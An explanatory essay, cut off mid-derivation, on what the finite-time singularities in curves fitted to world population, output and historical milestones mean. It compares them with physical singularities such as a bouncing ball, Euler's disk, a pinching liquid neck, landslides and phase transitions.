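# What a finite-time singularity in a fitted historical sequence means physically

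## How a curve fitted to the past produces a date

A finite-time singularity is a date at which a quantity in a mathematical model becomes infinite. In very long historical records, world population, world output and the frequency of major cosmic, biological and human events all change slowly for most of the record and very fast near the present. The simple equations that best fit these records reach infinity at a definite date, called the critical time (t*). Most published values of t* fall between 2026 and 2052. No population or economy can be infinite, so researchers have disagreed for decades about what, if anything, such a date refers to.

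The best known of these dates, Friday 13 November 2026, has just passed. It comes from *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which fitted world population with a curve that becomes infinite on that day. A month earlier, the world had around 8.3 billion people, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

The three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. They gathered 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ almost to 1960, and threw out any they suspected of copying another source. Then they used least squares to find three numbers: the date at which the curve becomes infinite, a constant that sets its scale, and an exponent that sets how sharply it bends. The date was 2026.87, plus or minus 5.50 years. The constant was 1.79×10¹¹, and the exponent was 0.990,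 so close to 1 that later writers usually round it. The estimates differed from the curve by about 7 percent on average, which is small for rough estimates covering nearly two thousand years.

The ".87" does correspond to 13 November, but the error bound, which runs from the spring of 2021 to the spring of 2032, is more important than the exact day. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the day was von Foerster's birthday and was chosen as a joke. Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with von Foerster, also calls the choice tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, doubts that anyone could have fitted all three numbers at once in the age of the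 slide rule. He suspects that von Foerster and his two coauthors settled on the date somewhat informally before fitting the other numbers, which would help explain how it matched a birthday to the second decimal place.

The approximate date was less arbitrary than the exact day. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated how precisely earlier rulers could have estimated t*, the date of the singularity, using the same equation and the population evidence of their own times. Charlemagne could have placed it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The estimate becomes more precise as the singularity approaches, provided population keeps following the curve.

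### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

In exponential growth a population adds the same percentage every year. If N is the number of people and r the yearly growth rate, then

dN/dt = rN.

At 2 percent a year, the population doubles about every 35 years for as long as the equation holds. It becomes enormous but is still finite at every date, so exponential growth has no singularity.

Hyperbolic growth differs by one power of N:

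dN/dt = N²/C,

where C is a constant. The growth rate is now N/C, so it rises with the population. Twice as many people grow twice as fast in percentage terms, which brings the next doubling sooner, which raises the rate again.

The easiest way to see where the date comes from is to follow 1/N instead of N. Under the hyperbolic law 1/N falls by the same amount, 1/C, every year. On a graph it is a straight line sloping downward, and such a line has to meet zero somewhere. The year in which it does so is t*, and when 1/N is zero, N is infinite. Turning the line back into a population gives

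N = C/(t* − t).

*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) recommends plotting the data this way, as physicists routinely do with data near phase transitions. The date is where a straight line drawn along the points crosses the axis.

With C = 1.8×10¹¹ and t* = 2026, both rounded from the 1960 fit, the formula gives 0.9 billion people when 200 years are left (1826), 1.8 billion when 100 are left (1926) and 3.6 billion when 50 are left (1976). Each halving of the time left doubles the population. *News just in* (Hart, 2026) dates the first billion to 1805, the second to 1926 and the fourth to 1974, so the rounded curve has the right shape but is about a tenth too low in the twentieth century. Near the end, the curve far exceeds any real population, giving 180 billion people with one year left and about 66 trillion with one day left.

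The doubling times tell the two kinds of growth apart without any fitting. On a hyperbolic curve a doubling always uses up half of the time left, so each one takes half as long as the one before. World population took more than 300 years to double to its first billion, by Hart's dates, then 121 years to reach two billion and 48 to reach four. No exponential has intervals like those. (The doubling after that also took 48 years, and by then the population had left the curve.)

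Squaring N is only one way to get a singularity. The general law, for any quantity y, is

dy/dt = a·y^(1+ε),

where a is a constant and ε (epsilon) measures how strongly size feeds back into growth. With ε = 0 this is the exponential, and with ε = 1 it is the hyperbolic law above. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, stress that any positive ε will do, however small. The quantity still reaches infinity at a finite date, only later.

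How much later follows from the same trick with the straight line. Under the general law it is y^(−ε) that falls steadily, by εa a year. Dividing its present height by that speed gives the time left, and since the current growth rate g equals a·y^ε, the answer simplifies to

time left = 1/(εg).

At 2 percent annual growth, 50 years remain if ε = 1, 100 if ε = 0.5, and 500 if ε = 0.1. In Johansen and Sornette's figures, world population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1970. With ε = 1, that growth rate alone gives 48 years remaining, so t* would have been 2018, within a decade of the 1960 answer.

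On the fitted curve, the growth rate g rises each year by exactly enough to bring t* one year nearer. If growth instead stays at 2 percent for a decade, the time left is still 50 years at the end of the decade, and t* has moved ten years later. A constant growth rate, however high, never produces a singularity. The rate has to keep rising with size, and anyone who quotes t* as a forecast is assuming that it will.

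In most species, growth slows as the population gets larger. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, compete for food, and their numbers level off. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that human growth speeds up with size because people communicate and so can act together as one player against nature, which becomes stronger as the coalition grows. Economists have a more specific account, which Roodman traces through Simon Kuznets, Ronald Lee and Michael Kremer. More people have more ideas, everyone can use the same idea at once, better techniques draw more output from the same land, and more output supports more people. The growth rate then depends on the size of the whole population, as the law with a positive ε requires. Exponential growth doesn't require people to share ideas. As Roodman observes, two separate populations that each grow at 1 percent also grow at 1 percent when added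 together. Under the hyperbolic law, two equal populations that begin to share their ideas would both start to grow twice as fast.

### Dates from lists of events

Another family of fits uses milestone series instead of population or economic data. A milestone series is a dated list of major events in cosmic, biological and human history whose spacing shrinks toward the present. In *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, Panov (2005) lists nineteen of what he calls biospheric revolutions, from the origin of life 4 billion years ago to the information revolution, which he dates to 1950. The list includes the Cambrian explosion, the first stone tools, farming and the first states. Panov found that the gaps between events shrink by a roughly constant factor of 2.67 ± 0.15.

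If every gap is 2.67 times shorter than the last, infinitely many gaps fit into a finite stretch of time. A gap of 1,000 years is followed by gaps of about 375, 140, 53 and 20 years, and so on, and together they add up to 1,000 × 2.67/1.67, or about 1,600 years. The date at the end of that period is t*. Panov's fit put it at 2004, plus or minus 15 years.

Individual gaps give much rougher estimates than the average. In Panov's list the Middle Ages begin in 500 and the modern period in 1500, a gap of 1,000 years, so by the sum just given the series should end around 2100. The next gap, to the steam age in 1830, is 330 years, and the one after, to 1950, is 120. The same sum applied to this last gap gives an end date of 2022. Panov allows each date to move by up to 30 percent and presents the list as a hypothesis for discussion.

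Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, treats the same kind of data as a rate. He divides one year by the number of years to the next milestone, which gives milestones per year, and fits the result against time. He did this for Panov's list and for a list of 27 milestones by Theodore Modis, which starts with the Milky Way and which the inventor Ray Kurzweil made famous in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In the form in which Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, restate them, the two fits are

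- 2.054/(2029 − t) milestones a year for the Modis–Kurzweil list;
- 1.886/(2027 − t) milestones a year for Panov's.

These are hyperbolas again, with t* in the denominator. The first gives about one milestone a century in 1829, one every five years in 2019 and two a year in 2028. If each gap is 2.67 times shorter than the last, each takes up the same share of the time left before t*, about 63 percent, so the rate of milestones must be inversely proportional to the time left.

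Both fits explain 99.9 percent of the variation, and Korotayev is struck by how nearly they agree, since Modis and Panov worked independently and used no source in common. The agreement on a date deserves less weight than it seems to, because the lists span billions of years on a logarithmic scale, where the early events have almost no effect on t*. Moving t* by 25 years changes the distance to the invention of farming by about a fifth of one percent. Only the last few milestones can distinguish 2004 from 2029, and their selection is the most open to argument. Panov got 2004 from his list. Korotayev got 2027 from the same list, but he fitted the rate instead of the event dates and used one more event, the collapse of the Communist bloc, to measure the final gap.

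These series also differ in what becomes infinite: the number of people in the population curve, and the rate of events in a milestone series. The number of events climbs very slowly, as the logarithm of 1/(t* − t). With Panov's factor, every tenfold cut in the time left adds between two and three milestones (ln 10/ln 2.67 = 2.3). Between 1,000 years and one year before t*, the population curve rises a thousandfold, from 180 million to 180 billion people, while a milestone series gains seven events. The total number of events also becomes infinite at t*, but following the series to its last second would take six more milestones between one year and one day before t*, and about twelve more between one day and one second before it.

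Korotayev calls the population law and the milestone law virtually identical because both have the form of a constant divided by the time left. Bellina and colleagues argue, more convincingly, that equating them is a mistake. In their model, population growth comes from encounters between pairs of people, and the number of pairs rises as the square of the population. New milestones come from combining any number of earlier ones, and the possible combinations multiply with each addition. The rate of events then grows exponentially with the number of events so far, and the solution to such an equation is a logarithm. So two hyperbolas with nearly the same t* can come from different processes, and their agreement is weak evidence that one process produced both.

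### The published dates

Fitting t* is harder than fitting the general shape of the curve, because a change in the date can be offset by a change in the exponent. Johansen and Sornette tried three dates for population, and Yakovenko lists the matching exponents as 0.88 for 2030, 1.01 for 2040 and 1.14 for 2050. When Johansen and Sornette fitted the date as well, a plain power law gave 2078 for population and 2067 or 2068 for American share prices. They call the location of the critical point in such fits "still not very reliable". They got their headline figure of 2052 after adding a log-periodic oscillation, a wave on the growth curve whose cycles shorten by a constant factor as t* approaches. They had theoretical reasons for adding the wave, but they acknowledge that an extra term improves almost any fit.

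The date also depends on the period fitted. Yakovenko finds that the fast hyperbola describes population only from about 1700 to 2000, and that a slower curve describes earlier growth. Refitting the hyperbola to those three centuries gives a t* of 2030 and a C of 2.63×10¹¹. For gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, Roodman estimates ε at 0.55. His model includes random shocks, so his date is the median of a probability distribution.

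| Source | Record | Critical time | What becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population, year 1 to 1958 | 2026.87 ± 5.5 | Number of people |
| Yakovenko | Population, 1700 to 2000 | 2030 | Number of people |
| Johansen and Sornette | Population and output from year 0, share prices from 1790 | 2052 ± 10 | People, output and share prices |
| Roodman | GWP since 10,000 BCE | 2047 (median) | Output |
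| Panov | 19 biospheric revolutions | 2004 ± 15 | Rate of events |
| Korotayev | Panov's list, refitted | 2027 | Rate of events |
| Korotayev | Modis–Kurzweil list, 27 milestones | 2029 | Rate of events |

Researchers interpret these dates in four ways. The most modest reading is that t* marks only where the equation fails. Bellina and colleagues, for instance, argue that it fails because a smooth curve describes things that come in whole numbers. Johansen and Sornette take t* as the sign of an abrupt regime change, a switch from one law of behaviour to another, which could be a crisis. Others expect a new mode of evolution to begin around t*, usually machine intelligence, and *Global Society as Singularity and Point of Transition* presents a hopeful version of this idea alongside the catastrophic one. Korotayev reads the date as an inflection point, where a rising curve stops steepening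 and starts to flatten.

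## What happens at finite-time singularities in physical systems

World history provides only one population curve, and nobody can yet observe what follows the later dates. Physicists know many systems in which some quantity in the equations becomes infinite at a definite moment, and they can watch most of these systems continue past it. *Comment on Moffat's Disk* (Ruina, 2002) traces such examples back to Newton's *Principia*, in which two particles that attract each other fall together. The useful facts about each system are which quantity becomes infinite in the equations, what prevents this in reality, and what the system does next.

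### A bouncing ball

Suppose someone drops a ball from a height of 1 metre, and it keeps 0.8 of its speed at every bounce. It falls for 0.45 seconds, lands at 4.4 metres a second, leaves the floor at 3.5 and stays in the air for 0.72 seconds. Flight time is proportional to take-off speed, so each flight lasts 0.8 times as long as the one before. The flight times form a geometric series, like the gaps between Panov's milestones, and add up to 0.72/(1 − 0.8), or 3.6 seconds. Counting the first fall, the ball makes infinitely many bounces within 4.1 seconds of its release.

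Each flight takes a fifth of the time left, so the ball bounces 5/(t* − t) times a second. It bounces five times a second with one second left, and 500 times a second with a hundredth of a second left. Korotayev's formulas for milestones have the same form, with years in place of seconds, and a ball that kept 37 percent of its speed at each bounce would match Panov's factor of 2.67. Someone who had only the list of bounce times would see events crowding toward a definite moment, which is when the ball comes to rest on the floor.

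The bouncing-ball equation doesn't predict that the ball comes to rest. People assume it does because they have seen balls come to rest. *On the Stopping Time of a Bouncing Ball* (Cherubini, Metafune and Paparella, 2007) calls the model "meaningless" after t*, the time by which infinitely many bounces have occurred. The model's only rule calculates the speed after each bounce from the speed after the previous one, and an infinite sequence of bounces has no last bounce from which to calculate what happens next.

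A real ball makes a limited number of bounces. In the example, the 36th bounce rises only about 100 nanometres (a ten-thousandth of a millimetre), 1.4 milliseconds before t*. Bhadra and Ghosh (2020), in *Vibrational Effects on the Coefficient of Restitution*, put the end of real bouncing at drop heights of 50 to 100 nanometres. At that scale, molecular attraction and tiny bridges of liquid between the two surfaces absorb the remaining energy, and the ball sticks. When their robotic arm dropped a steel ball from 6 centimetres onto a steel plate 20 millimetres thick, the ball bounced 73 times at the centre of the plate and 40 times near the edge. The ratio between bounces also stopped being constant before the bouncing ended. At speeds below a centimetre a second, the ball occasionally left the plate faster than it had arrived, because the plate was still vibrating from earlier impacts.

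The singularity in the simpler model came from treating the ball as perfectly rigid. Cherubini and colleagues instead modelled the ball as two masses joined by a damped spring, and proved that it can't make infinitely many impacts in a finite time. After many impacts, the duration of the nth flight falls only as 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. This model has no t*, yet the ball still settles to rest.

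### Euler's disk

A coin that someone spins on a table ends by tipping over and rolling round on its rim, with a rattle that speeds up until it suddenly stops. Euler's disk, a toy with a heavy steel disk and a smooth base, makes this last for up to 150 seconds. If the disk has radius R and a small tilt θ, the point of contact runs round at a rate Ω that obeys

Ω² = 4g/(Rθ),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The disk's energy is proportional to θ. As friction drains the energy the disk sinks, and as it sinks Ω rises, so a perfectly flat disk would have an infinite Ω. The wobble gets faster because the disk is running out of energy. A diverging quantity can therefore be a symptom of a system running down.

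Moffatt (2000), in *Euler's disk and its finite-time singularity*, attributed the loss of energy to the thin layer of air between disk and table. He calculated that the disk's angle to the table, θ, falls as the cube root of the time left and that the singularity arrives after about 100 seconds. Ruina objected that a wedding ring shudders to a stop in the same way, though it has no flat layer of air beneath it, and that the toy runs for only a few seconds when its base stands on a carpet. He added that the singularity is not evidence that air causes the loss, because the disk has a finite store of energy and any loss that doesn't fade away will exhaust it in a finite time. Experiments in *Rolling/Slipping Motion of Euler's Disk* suggested that most of the loss comes from friction with the surface and little from air. A review by Leine, which *Imperfections, impacts, and the singularity of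 Euler's disk* (2017) summarises, attributed the energy loss in the last few seconds to friction, with air mattering most only in the last milliseconds.

Thorne, Zareei and colleagues (2026), in *Air Drag Controls the Finite-Time Singularity of Euler's Disk*, found that both sides were partly right. They filmed the last ten seconds of motion at 1,000 frames a second. Early on, θ fell roughly as the 2/3 power of the time left, as rolling friction predicts. In the last tenth of a second, the exponent averaged 0.46 ± 0.04. A refined theory of air drag gives 4/9, or 0.44, but some kinds of friction give 0.5, so the exponent alone could not distinguish air drag from friction.

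Experiments with different disks and air pressures settled whether air drag or rolling friction dominates as a spinning disk comes to rest. Heavier disks reached smaller tilts at the same time before the singularity, t*, as expected from air drag but not from the usual models of rolling friction. Removing 90% of the air reduced the energy loss near the end. A steel ring, which has no middle for the air to drag on, never switched to the air-drag law. Rolling friction still dissipates most of the energy over the whole run, and air drag dominates only in the final seconds.

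Very close to t*, the rolling law would require the disk to fall faster than gravity can pull it, so the disk loses contact with the table. Thorne and colleagues estimate that this happens 1.6 to 3.2 milliseconds before t*, depending on the disk's weight. The disk keeps moving for 2 to 5 milliseconds after the fitted t* and then lies flat. The toy exceeds 100 turns a second, but its rate stays finite. In the air-drag stage, Ω is proportional to the time left before t* raised to the power −2/9, so it would grow less than fivefold between one second and one millisecond before t*.

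### A liquid neck

Before a drop falls from a tap, a neck of water joins it to the water above. Surface tension squeezes the neck, and the pressure rises as the neck thins, driving the water out faster. In the equations of fluid flow, the neck's radius goes to zero and the curvature of its surface goes to infinity at a finite time t*.

Sanjay (2026), in *Singularities in Soft Matter Systems*, derives two simple laws for the radius h, one for each force that can hold the liquid back:

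- if inertia resists, h is about (γ/ρ)^(1/3) × (t* − t)^(2/3);
- if viscosity resists, h is about (γ/μ) × (t* − t).

Here γ is the surface tension, ρ the density and μ the viscosity. Water follows the inertial law until the neck is extremely thin. For water, the law gives a radius of roughly 0.4 millimetres a millisecond before the neck breaks, 4 micrometres a microsecond before and 40 nanometres a nanosecond before.

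The equations stop applying at about that last size. According to Eggers, in *Hydrodynamic Singularities*, short-range forces between molecules become important in threads between 10 and 100 nanometres thick, and the idea of a sharp surface no longer makes sense for thinner ones. Random thermal motion disturbs even threads a micrometre thick. *Dynamics of nanojets* explains that in jets a few nanometres wide, this noise drives the final break and surface tension becomes irrelevant. The continuum equations therefore stop describing a neck of water within a few billionths of a second of t*, and the water then separates into two bodies.

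In 1993, Eggers worked out the shape of the neck in the last stage before it breaks, when inertia, viscosity and surface tension all matter. In *Theory of Drop Formation*, he followed the flow through the break and found that two liquids with the same density, viscosity and surface tension but different molecules would look alike afterwards. In the last moments, only a tiny region around the pinch point moves fast enough to matter. The liquid outside it hardly has time to move, so it has the same shape just before and just after the break, and that shape determines how the two new surfaces spring back. Above the molecular scale, the equations have only one continuation, in which the liquid is split into two separate halves.

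The neck is the best case for predicting what follows a singularity, because the theory that breaks down at t* also determines what comes next. But Eggers got the answer from the full equations of flow, and a graph of the neck's radius against time wouldn't have supplied it.

A small amount of polymer can prevent a thinning liquid neck from reaching a singularity. In Sanjay's account, the long molecules stretch along the neck and resist thinning with a stress that grows as 1/h⁴, while the pressure from surface tension grows only as 1/h. The polymer stress eventually catches up with the pressure, and the neck becomes a long-lived filament that thins exponentially, with no finite t*. The same polymer has almost no effect in the liquid around a pinching air bubble, because the flow there stretches the molecules in another direction and their stress grows only as 1/h², no faster than the inertia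 that drives the collapse. Early on, a neck with polymer thins much like one without it, so a forecaster needs to know that the polymer is there and how the flow will stretch it.

### Slopes and rocks near rupture

Geologists use singular curves to forecast real disasters. The volcanologist Barry Voight proposed a law in 1988 for predicting eruptions, and *Acoustic Emission Cascade Predicting Progression to Failure of Rock and Bone* (2025) describes it as still an important basis for forecasting landslides, rockbursts and eruptions. It says that a warning signal, such as the movement of a slope, speeds up in proportion to a power of its present speed:

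acceleration = K × (speed)^α,

where K and α are constants. This is the general growth law for y, with speed in the place of y and α in the place of 1 + ε, so α = 2 gives a hyperbola, as *Multi-sensor remote sensing captures geometry and slow-to-fast sliding transition* sets out.

When α = 2, a plot of 1/speed against time is a straight line that a forecaster can extend to zero, as with 1/N for population. If a slope is creeping at 1 centimetre a day and ten days later at 2, 1/speed has halved, and the line reaches zero after ten more days. The real speed never becomes infinite, because inertia, which the law leaves out, limits how quickly the slope can accelerate. Once friction no longer holds the slope, gravity and the mass of the rock govern how fast it falls.

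The mountainside above the Vaiont reservoir in the Italian Alps accelerated for about 70 days and collapsed on 9 October 1963. About 0.3 cubic kilometres of rock slid into the reservoir at 20 metres a second, and the wave that came over the dam killed 2,000 people. In *Towards Landslide Predictions*, Sornette, Helmstetter and colleagues cut the record off at earlier and earlier dates to see what a forecaster could have known. They could predict the date of the collapse to within about a day up to 20 days in advance. However, they ran this test decades later and kept only fits with a singularity, even when a fit without one was better.

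That choice matters because another slope, La Clapière in the French Alps, accelerated strongly for two years but began to slow after 1988 and stabilised. Sornette and colleagues explain both slopes with one model of friction. If friction weakens as the rock slides faster, the slide runs away to a singularity. If friction strengthens with speed, the slope can still accelerate for a while, but it then levels off at a steady speed. The two regimes are hard to tell apart from the records. At Vaiont, the speeds at the best-fitted measuring points favoured the runaway regime, though the stable regime fitted almost as well. When the team fitted the distances moved instead of the speeds, all four points came out in the stable regime, even though the mountainside had collapsed. When they fitted artificial data from a runaway slide with added noise, 2 of the 15 fits also gave the stable regime. Nor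 could they rule out that La Clapière had been heading for collapse until something changed at its base.

Vasseur, Wadsworth and colleagues (2015), in *Heterogeneity*, made synthetic samples containing different amounts of gas and strained them until they broke. The more uneven the material, the more accurately the acceleration of cracking predicted the moment of failure, but a forecaster who has only a curve doesn't know how uneven the material is.

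Most of the successes come from hindsight. *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment* (Lei, Sornette and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that makes forecasts in advance for Axial, an underwater volcano about 500 kilometres off Oregon. The model, a power law with a log-periodic oscillation, had fitted 109 past landslides, eruptions and similar events, but nobody had used it to forecast an eruption before it happened. Since 8 November 2025 the researchers have issued a sealed forecast about once a month. They publish a digital fingerprint of each file, so that they can't alter it later unnoticed, and will open the files after the next eruption. The twelfth release uses data up to 28 October 2026. The researchers say that no reliable framework for forecasting eruptions exists yet.

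An older method has had mixed results at Axial. Scientists used the swelling of the seafloor to forecast the 2015 eruption seven months ahead, within a one-year window. Science News' *An underwater volcano off Oregon didn't erupt in 2025 after all* reports that they then expected another eruption before the end of 2025, which did not happen. That forecast relied on the pattern of earlier eruptions, not a curve with a singularity, so its failure is evidence against the regularity of Axial's eruptions more than against Voight's law.

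### Phase transitions

A phase transition is a change in the state of a material, such as freezing or the loss of magnetism in hot iron. At some transitions the material's response to a small disturbance becomes infinite in theory. Yakovenko mentions ferroelectric crystals, which become permanently polarised when they cool below a certain temperature T₀. Their permittivity, which measures how strongly they polarise in an electric field, varies as 1/|T − T₀|. Physicists find T₀ by plotting the reciprocal of the permittivity, as with 1/N. Below T₀ the crystal is in a new phase and stays polarised without an electric field.

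This infinity appears only in the limit where the number of particles in the crystal goes to infinity. Statistical mechanics calculates a material's properties from a sum with one term for every possible arrangement of its particles, and each term varies smoothly with temperature. In a simple model with a finite number of particles, each of which can be in a few states, the sum has finitely many terms, so it is also smooth and nothing derived from it can jump or become infinite.

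The Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours, shows what a finite sample does instead. Near the critical temperature its response to a magnetic field rises to a rounded peak. In two dimensions, doubling the side of the grid makes the peak about 3.4 times higher and half as wide. In a piece of material large enough to hold, the rounding due to size is usually too narrow to measure, and the peak looks like a true infinity. (Yakovenko rounds off the population hyperbola in a similar way, with a peak in place of the singularity.)

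Phase transitions differ from the other cases because the singularity occurs at a particular temperature rather than a particular time. It can be given a date only if someone changes the temperature steadily. If a sample is 10 degrees above T₀ and cools by 1 degree an hour, it will reach the transition in ten hours. If the cooling stops, the sample stays at its current temperature, and the experimenter can warm it again.

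### The same curve with different endings

In every case some physical effect that the equations leave out becomes important near the singularity and takes over. The endings differ, although four of the five systems can follow exactly the same law:

| System | Diverging quantity | Law near the singularity | What takes over | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | Bounces per second | 1/(t* − t) | Adhesion | Rest |
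| Euler's disk | Rate of wobble | 1/(t* − t)^(2/9) | Loss of contact | Rest |
| Neck of very viscous liquid | Curvature of the surface | 1/(t* − t) | Molecular forces and noise | Two separate bodies |
| Slope at Vaiont | Speed of sliding | 1/(t* − t) | Inertia | Collapse |
| Ferroelectric crystal | Permittivity | 1/\|T − T₀\| | Finite size | A new phase |

World population followed the same law, so the shape of its curve doesn't show which kind of ending to expect. Better data would not change this, because the four curves differ only in their units and constants. In each physical case, we know what endings to expect from information outside the curve. A ball loses energy at every bounce, surface tension can cut a thread in two, and friction at the base of a slope may weaken or strengthen with speed.

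Johansen and Sornette, who apply the physics of rupture to world history, write that singularities are never present in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". The cases support a weaker claim, that the old law stops applying near t* and something else governs afterwards. The new regime may be unimportant, such as a ball resting on a floor. At La Clapière, the acceleration ended without the collapse that a runaway fit would have predicted.

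The physical systems also follow their curves over a much larger proportional range of time before t* than population did. The idealised ball follows its law from 3.6 seconds before t* to 1.4 milliseconds before it, a factor of about 2,500. By Johansen and Sornette's dates, the population record starts some 2,050 years before t* and growth peaked about 80 years before it, a factor of about 25. Other curves, including ones with no singularity, are more likely to fit data that cover a smaller range.

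### Whether the infinity carries information

Philosophers of physics disagree about what singularities contribute to an explanation, and they argue from some of the same systems. In *The Devil in the Details* (2002) and later work on breaking drops, Robert Batterman notes that different liquids pinch off in the same shape. A calculation that followed every molecule in one drop would reproduce how that drop breaks, but it wouldn't explain why a drop of another liquid breaks in the same way. The solution near the singularity explains this because most of the differences between the liquids have no effect there. Batterman concludes that the singularity carries physical information and that removing it would remove the explanation. He takes a similar view of phase transitions such as boiling, which he considers a real discontinuity that thermodynamics correctly represents with a singularity.

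His critics accept the mathematics but see the infinity as an artefact of idealisation. In *Less is Different* (2011), Jeremy Butterfield argues that a weaker form of the striking behaviour already appears in finite systems, and that this weaker form is the physically real one. For example, the rounded peak of the Ising model gets taller and narrower as the grid grows, and the change of phase becomes obvious while the grid is still finite.

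John Norton, in *Approximation and Idealization* (2012), distinguishes approximations from idealisations, which physicists often confuse. An approximation is a slightly inaccurate description of a real system. An idealisation is a different, imaginary system that stands in for the real one, and an infinite idealisation may have strange properties or may not exist. As a sphere grows, the ratio of its surface area to its volume falls toward zero, so zero is a good approximation for a very large sphere, but there is no infinite sphere whose ratio is zero. Norton thinks physics needs only the approximation.

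The experiments support the critics' view of the infinity itself. Cherubini and colleagues removed it from the bouncing ball, and the ball still came to rest. But Batterman is right that the approach to a singularity can be informative. By studying the singular solution, Eggers found that breaking necks share a common shape over a wide range of sizes above the molecular scale. A physicist can state that regularity without supposing that anything became infinite. Similarly, a real shock wave is about as thick as the distance a molecule travels between collisions, but the energy it dissipates stays the same as the thickness in the equations goes to zero. Treating the shock as infinitely thin therefore introduces almost no error on larger scales.

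Other singularities give false predictions if taken literally. For a raindrop sliding down a window, the usual assumption that liquid touching the glass doesn't move implies an infinite force at the drop's edge, which would prevent the drop from sliding. Sanjay uses singularities like this to find out what a theory has left out, in this case perhaps a tiny amount of slip against the glass. The size of the missing effect also weakly influences the angle of the drop's visible edge, so here small-scale details affect what people can see. Eggers likewise treats the pinching neck as physically significant, but attributes the infinities that many expect in the equations for a fluid without viscosity to leaving viscosity out.

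The most famous singularities are those of general relativity, at the centres of black holes and at the beginning of the universe, where the curvature of spacetime becomes infinite. No one can observe what happens there. In *Four Attitudes Towards Singularities in the Search for a Theory of Quantum Gravity* (2022), Karen Crowther and Sebastian De Haro sort physicists' responses into four attitudes. Two call for removing the singularity, either within existing theory or through a more fundamental theory of quantum gravity, and the other two leave it in place. Crowther and De Haro don't rank the four, but they point out that only one treats the infinity as a reason to look for a new theory.

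## The reading that the date only marks where the equation fails

Von Foerster and his coauthors also ran their population equation backwards. It put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe. They told this as a joke, and explained that the equation assumes people communicate, which makes little sense when there are hardly any people. On the most modest reading of t*, there is no reason to expect an event in 2026 or 2047 either, because those dates also come from using an equation where it doesn't apply. Koppl and colleagues write in *Explaining Technology* (2023), which Bellina and colleagues quote, that a singularity would "mark the point at which our model no longer applies".

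### What von Foerster wanted from the date

The full title of the 1960 paper gives the day on which population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown in the last two ...", and the paper ends by arguing that growth should not continue that way. It proposes a "peoplo-stat" to control population as a thermostat controls temperature. To hold the population steady, births have to match deaths. Since nobody wanted people to die younger, the birth rate would have to fall by about half, to a little over two children per family. The paper mentions heavy taxes on larger families as one possible method and space travel without permission to return as another.

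Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists another contribution by the same three, *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*, from April 1962. Demographers usually use "projection" for the result of stated assumptions and "forecast" for a claim about what will happen. The 1960 date is a projection because it was stated with an "if".

Rocha recalls from a conversation with von Foerster that von Foerster wanted the paper to show how hopeless it is to predict with a model whose rules never change, and to get people to limit their numbers before finite resources did. Rocha connects this with von Foerster's interest in self-organising systems, which adapt, so their past behaviour is a poor guide to their future.

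Other evidence suggests that the three took their equation more seriously than that. They wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years, and that technology would keep feeding everyone for at least three more generations. TIME magazine presented von Foerster as the latest person to warn of extinction, though with "earnest and scholarly equations". According to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*, the demographer Ansley Coale wrote to *Science* in 1961 that most of his colleagues took the paper for a joke and that the theory could not survive scrutiny. The three answered that births and deaths might be enough to explain a population of fruit flies, but not a human one, and suggested that Coale ask a physicist for help with the equations. They were defending the growth law, though they doubted that people would let it run to the end, or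 at least hoped to prevent that.

### A pattern that held for a while

The economist Javier Birchenall, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, revisited the paper in *Science* in October 2026. News.at's *Weltuntergang am 13.11.2026* (2026) reports that he considers the mathematics valid and agrees with von Foerster that growth was accelerating, but thinks von Foerster mistakenly treated a temporary demographic change as a timeless law. Birchenall warns against making the same mistake with today's falling birth rates, and makes his own deliberately provocative forecast from Japan's current rate of natural decline. Rocha complains that Birchenall missed the joke. They disagree about what von Foerster believed, but neither thinks the date was a sound forecast.

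Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, gave News.at a more specific reason why the law had to fail, which is that biology limits how many children women can have. Suppose that a quarter of all people are women of childbearing age, that each has a baby every year and that nobody dies. The population would then grow by 25 percent a year. On the hyperbola, the growth rate is one divided by the number of years left before the singularity, so it passes 25 percent four years before that date. If each woman has a baby every four years instead, the limit is about 6 percent, and the curve passes it sixteen years before the date.

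The acceleration stopped well before either limit. Ediev explains that the rapid growth of recent centuries came mostly from falling mortality, especially among children. That gain could happen only once, because when nearly all children survive, few child deaths are left to prevent. When it ran out depended on medicine, sanitation and food, none of which appears in the equation. Ediev adds that people have since built the peoplo-stat themselves. In surveys almost everywhere, they say they want about two children.

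### Continuous and discrete models

Bellina and colleagues give a mathematical version of the argument. They start from the theory of the adjacent possible, developed by the biologist Stuart Kauffman, which holds that new things come from combining things that already exist. If M is the number of elements so far, and nothing is ever lost, the simplest form of their growth equation is

M(next) = M + A·(2^M − 1).

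The bracket is the number of ways to choose one or more of M elements, and A is the share of these combinations that succeed. Ten elements give 1,023 combinations, and twenty give more than a million.

For milestones they assume that large combinations succeed less often. A combination of i elements gets the weight α^i, where α is a number between 0 and 1, and the sum over all combinations is then close to (1 + α)^M. They next let the time between steps shrink to nothing. This is the continuous limit, and it turns the equation into

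dM/dt = ν·e^(βM), with β = ln(1 + α),

where ν sets the time scale. The rate of new events, ρ = dM/dt, then obeys

dρ/dt = βρ².

This is the hyperbolic law again, with the event rate in place of population. If the rate is ρ₀ at time t₀, it becomes infinite at t* = t₀ + 1/(βρ₀).

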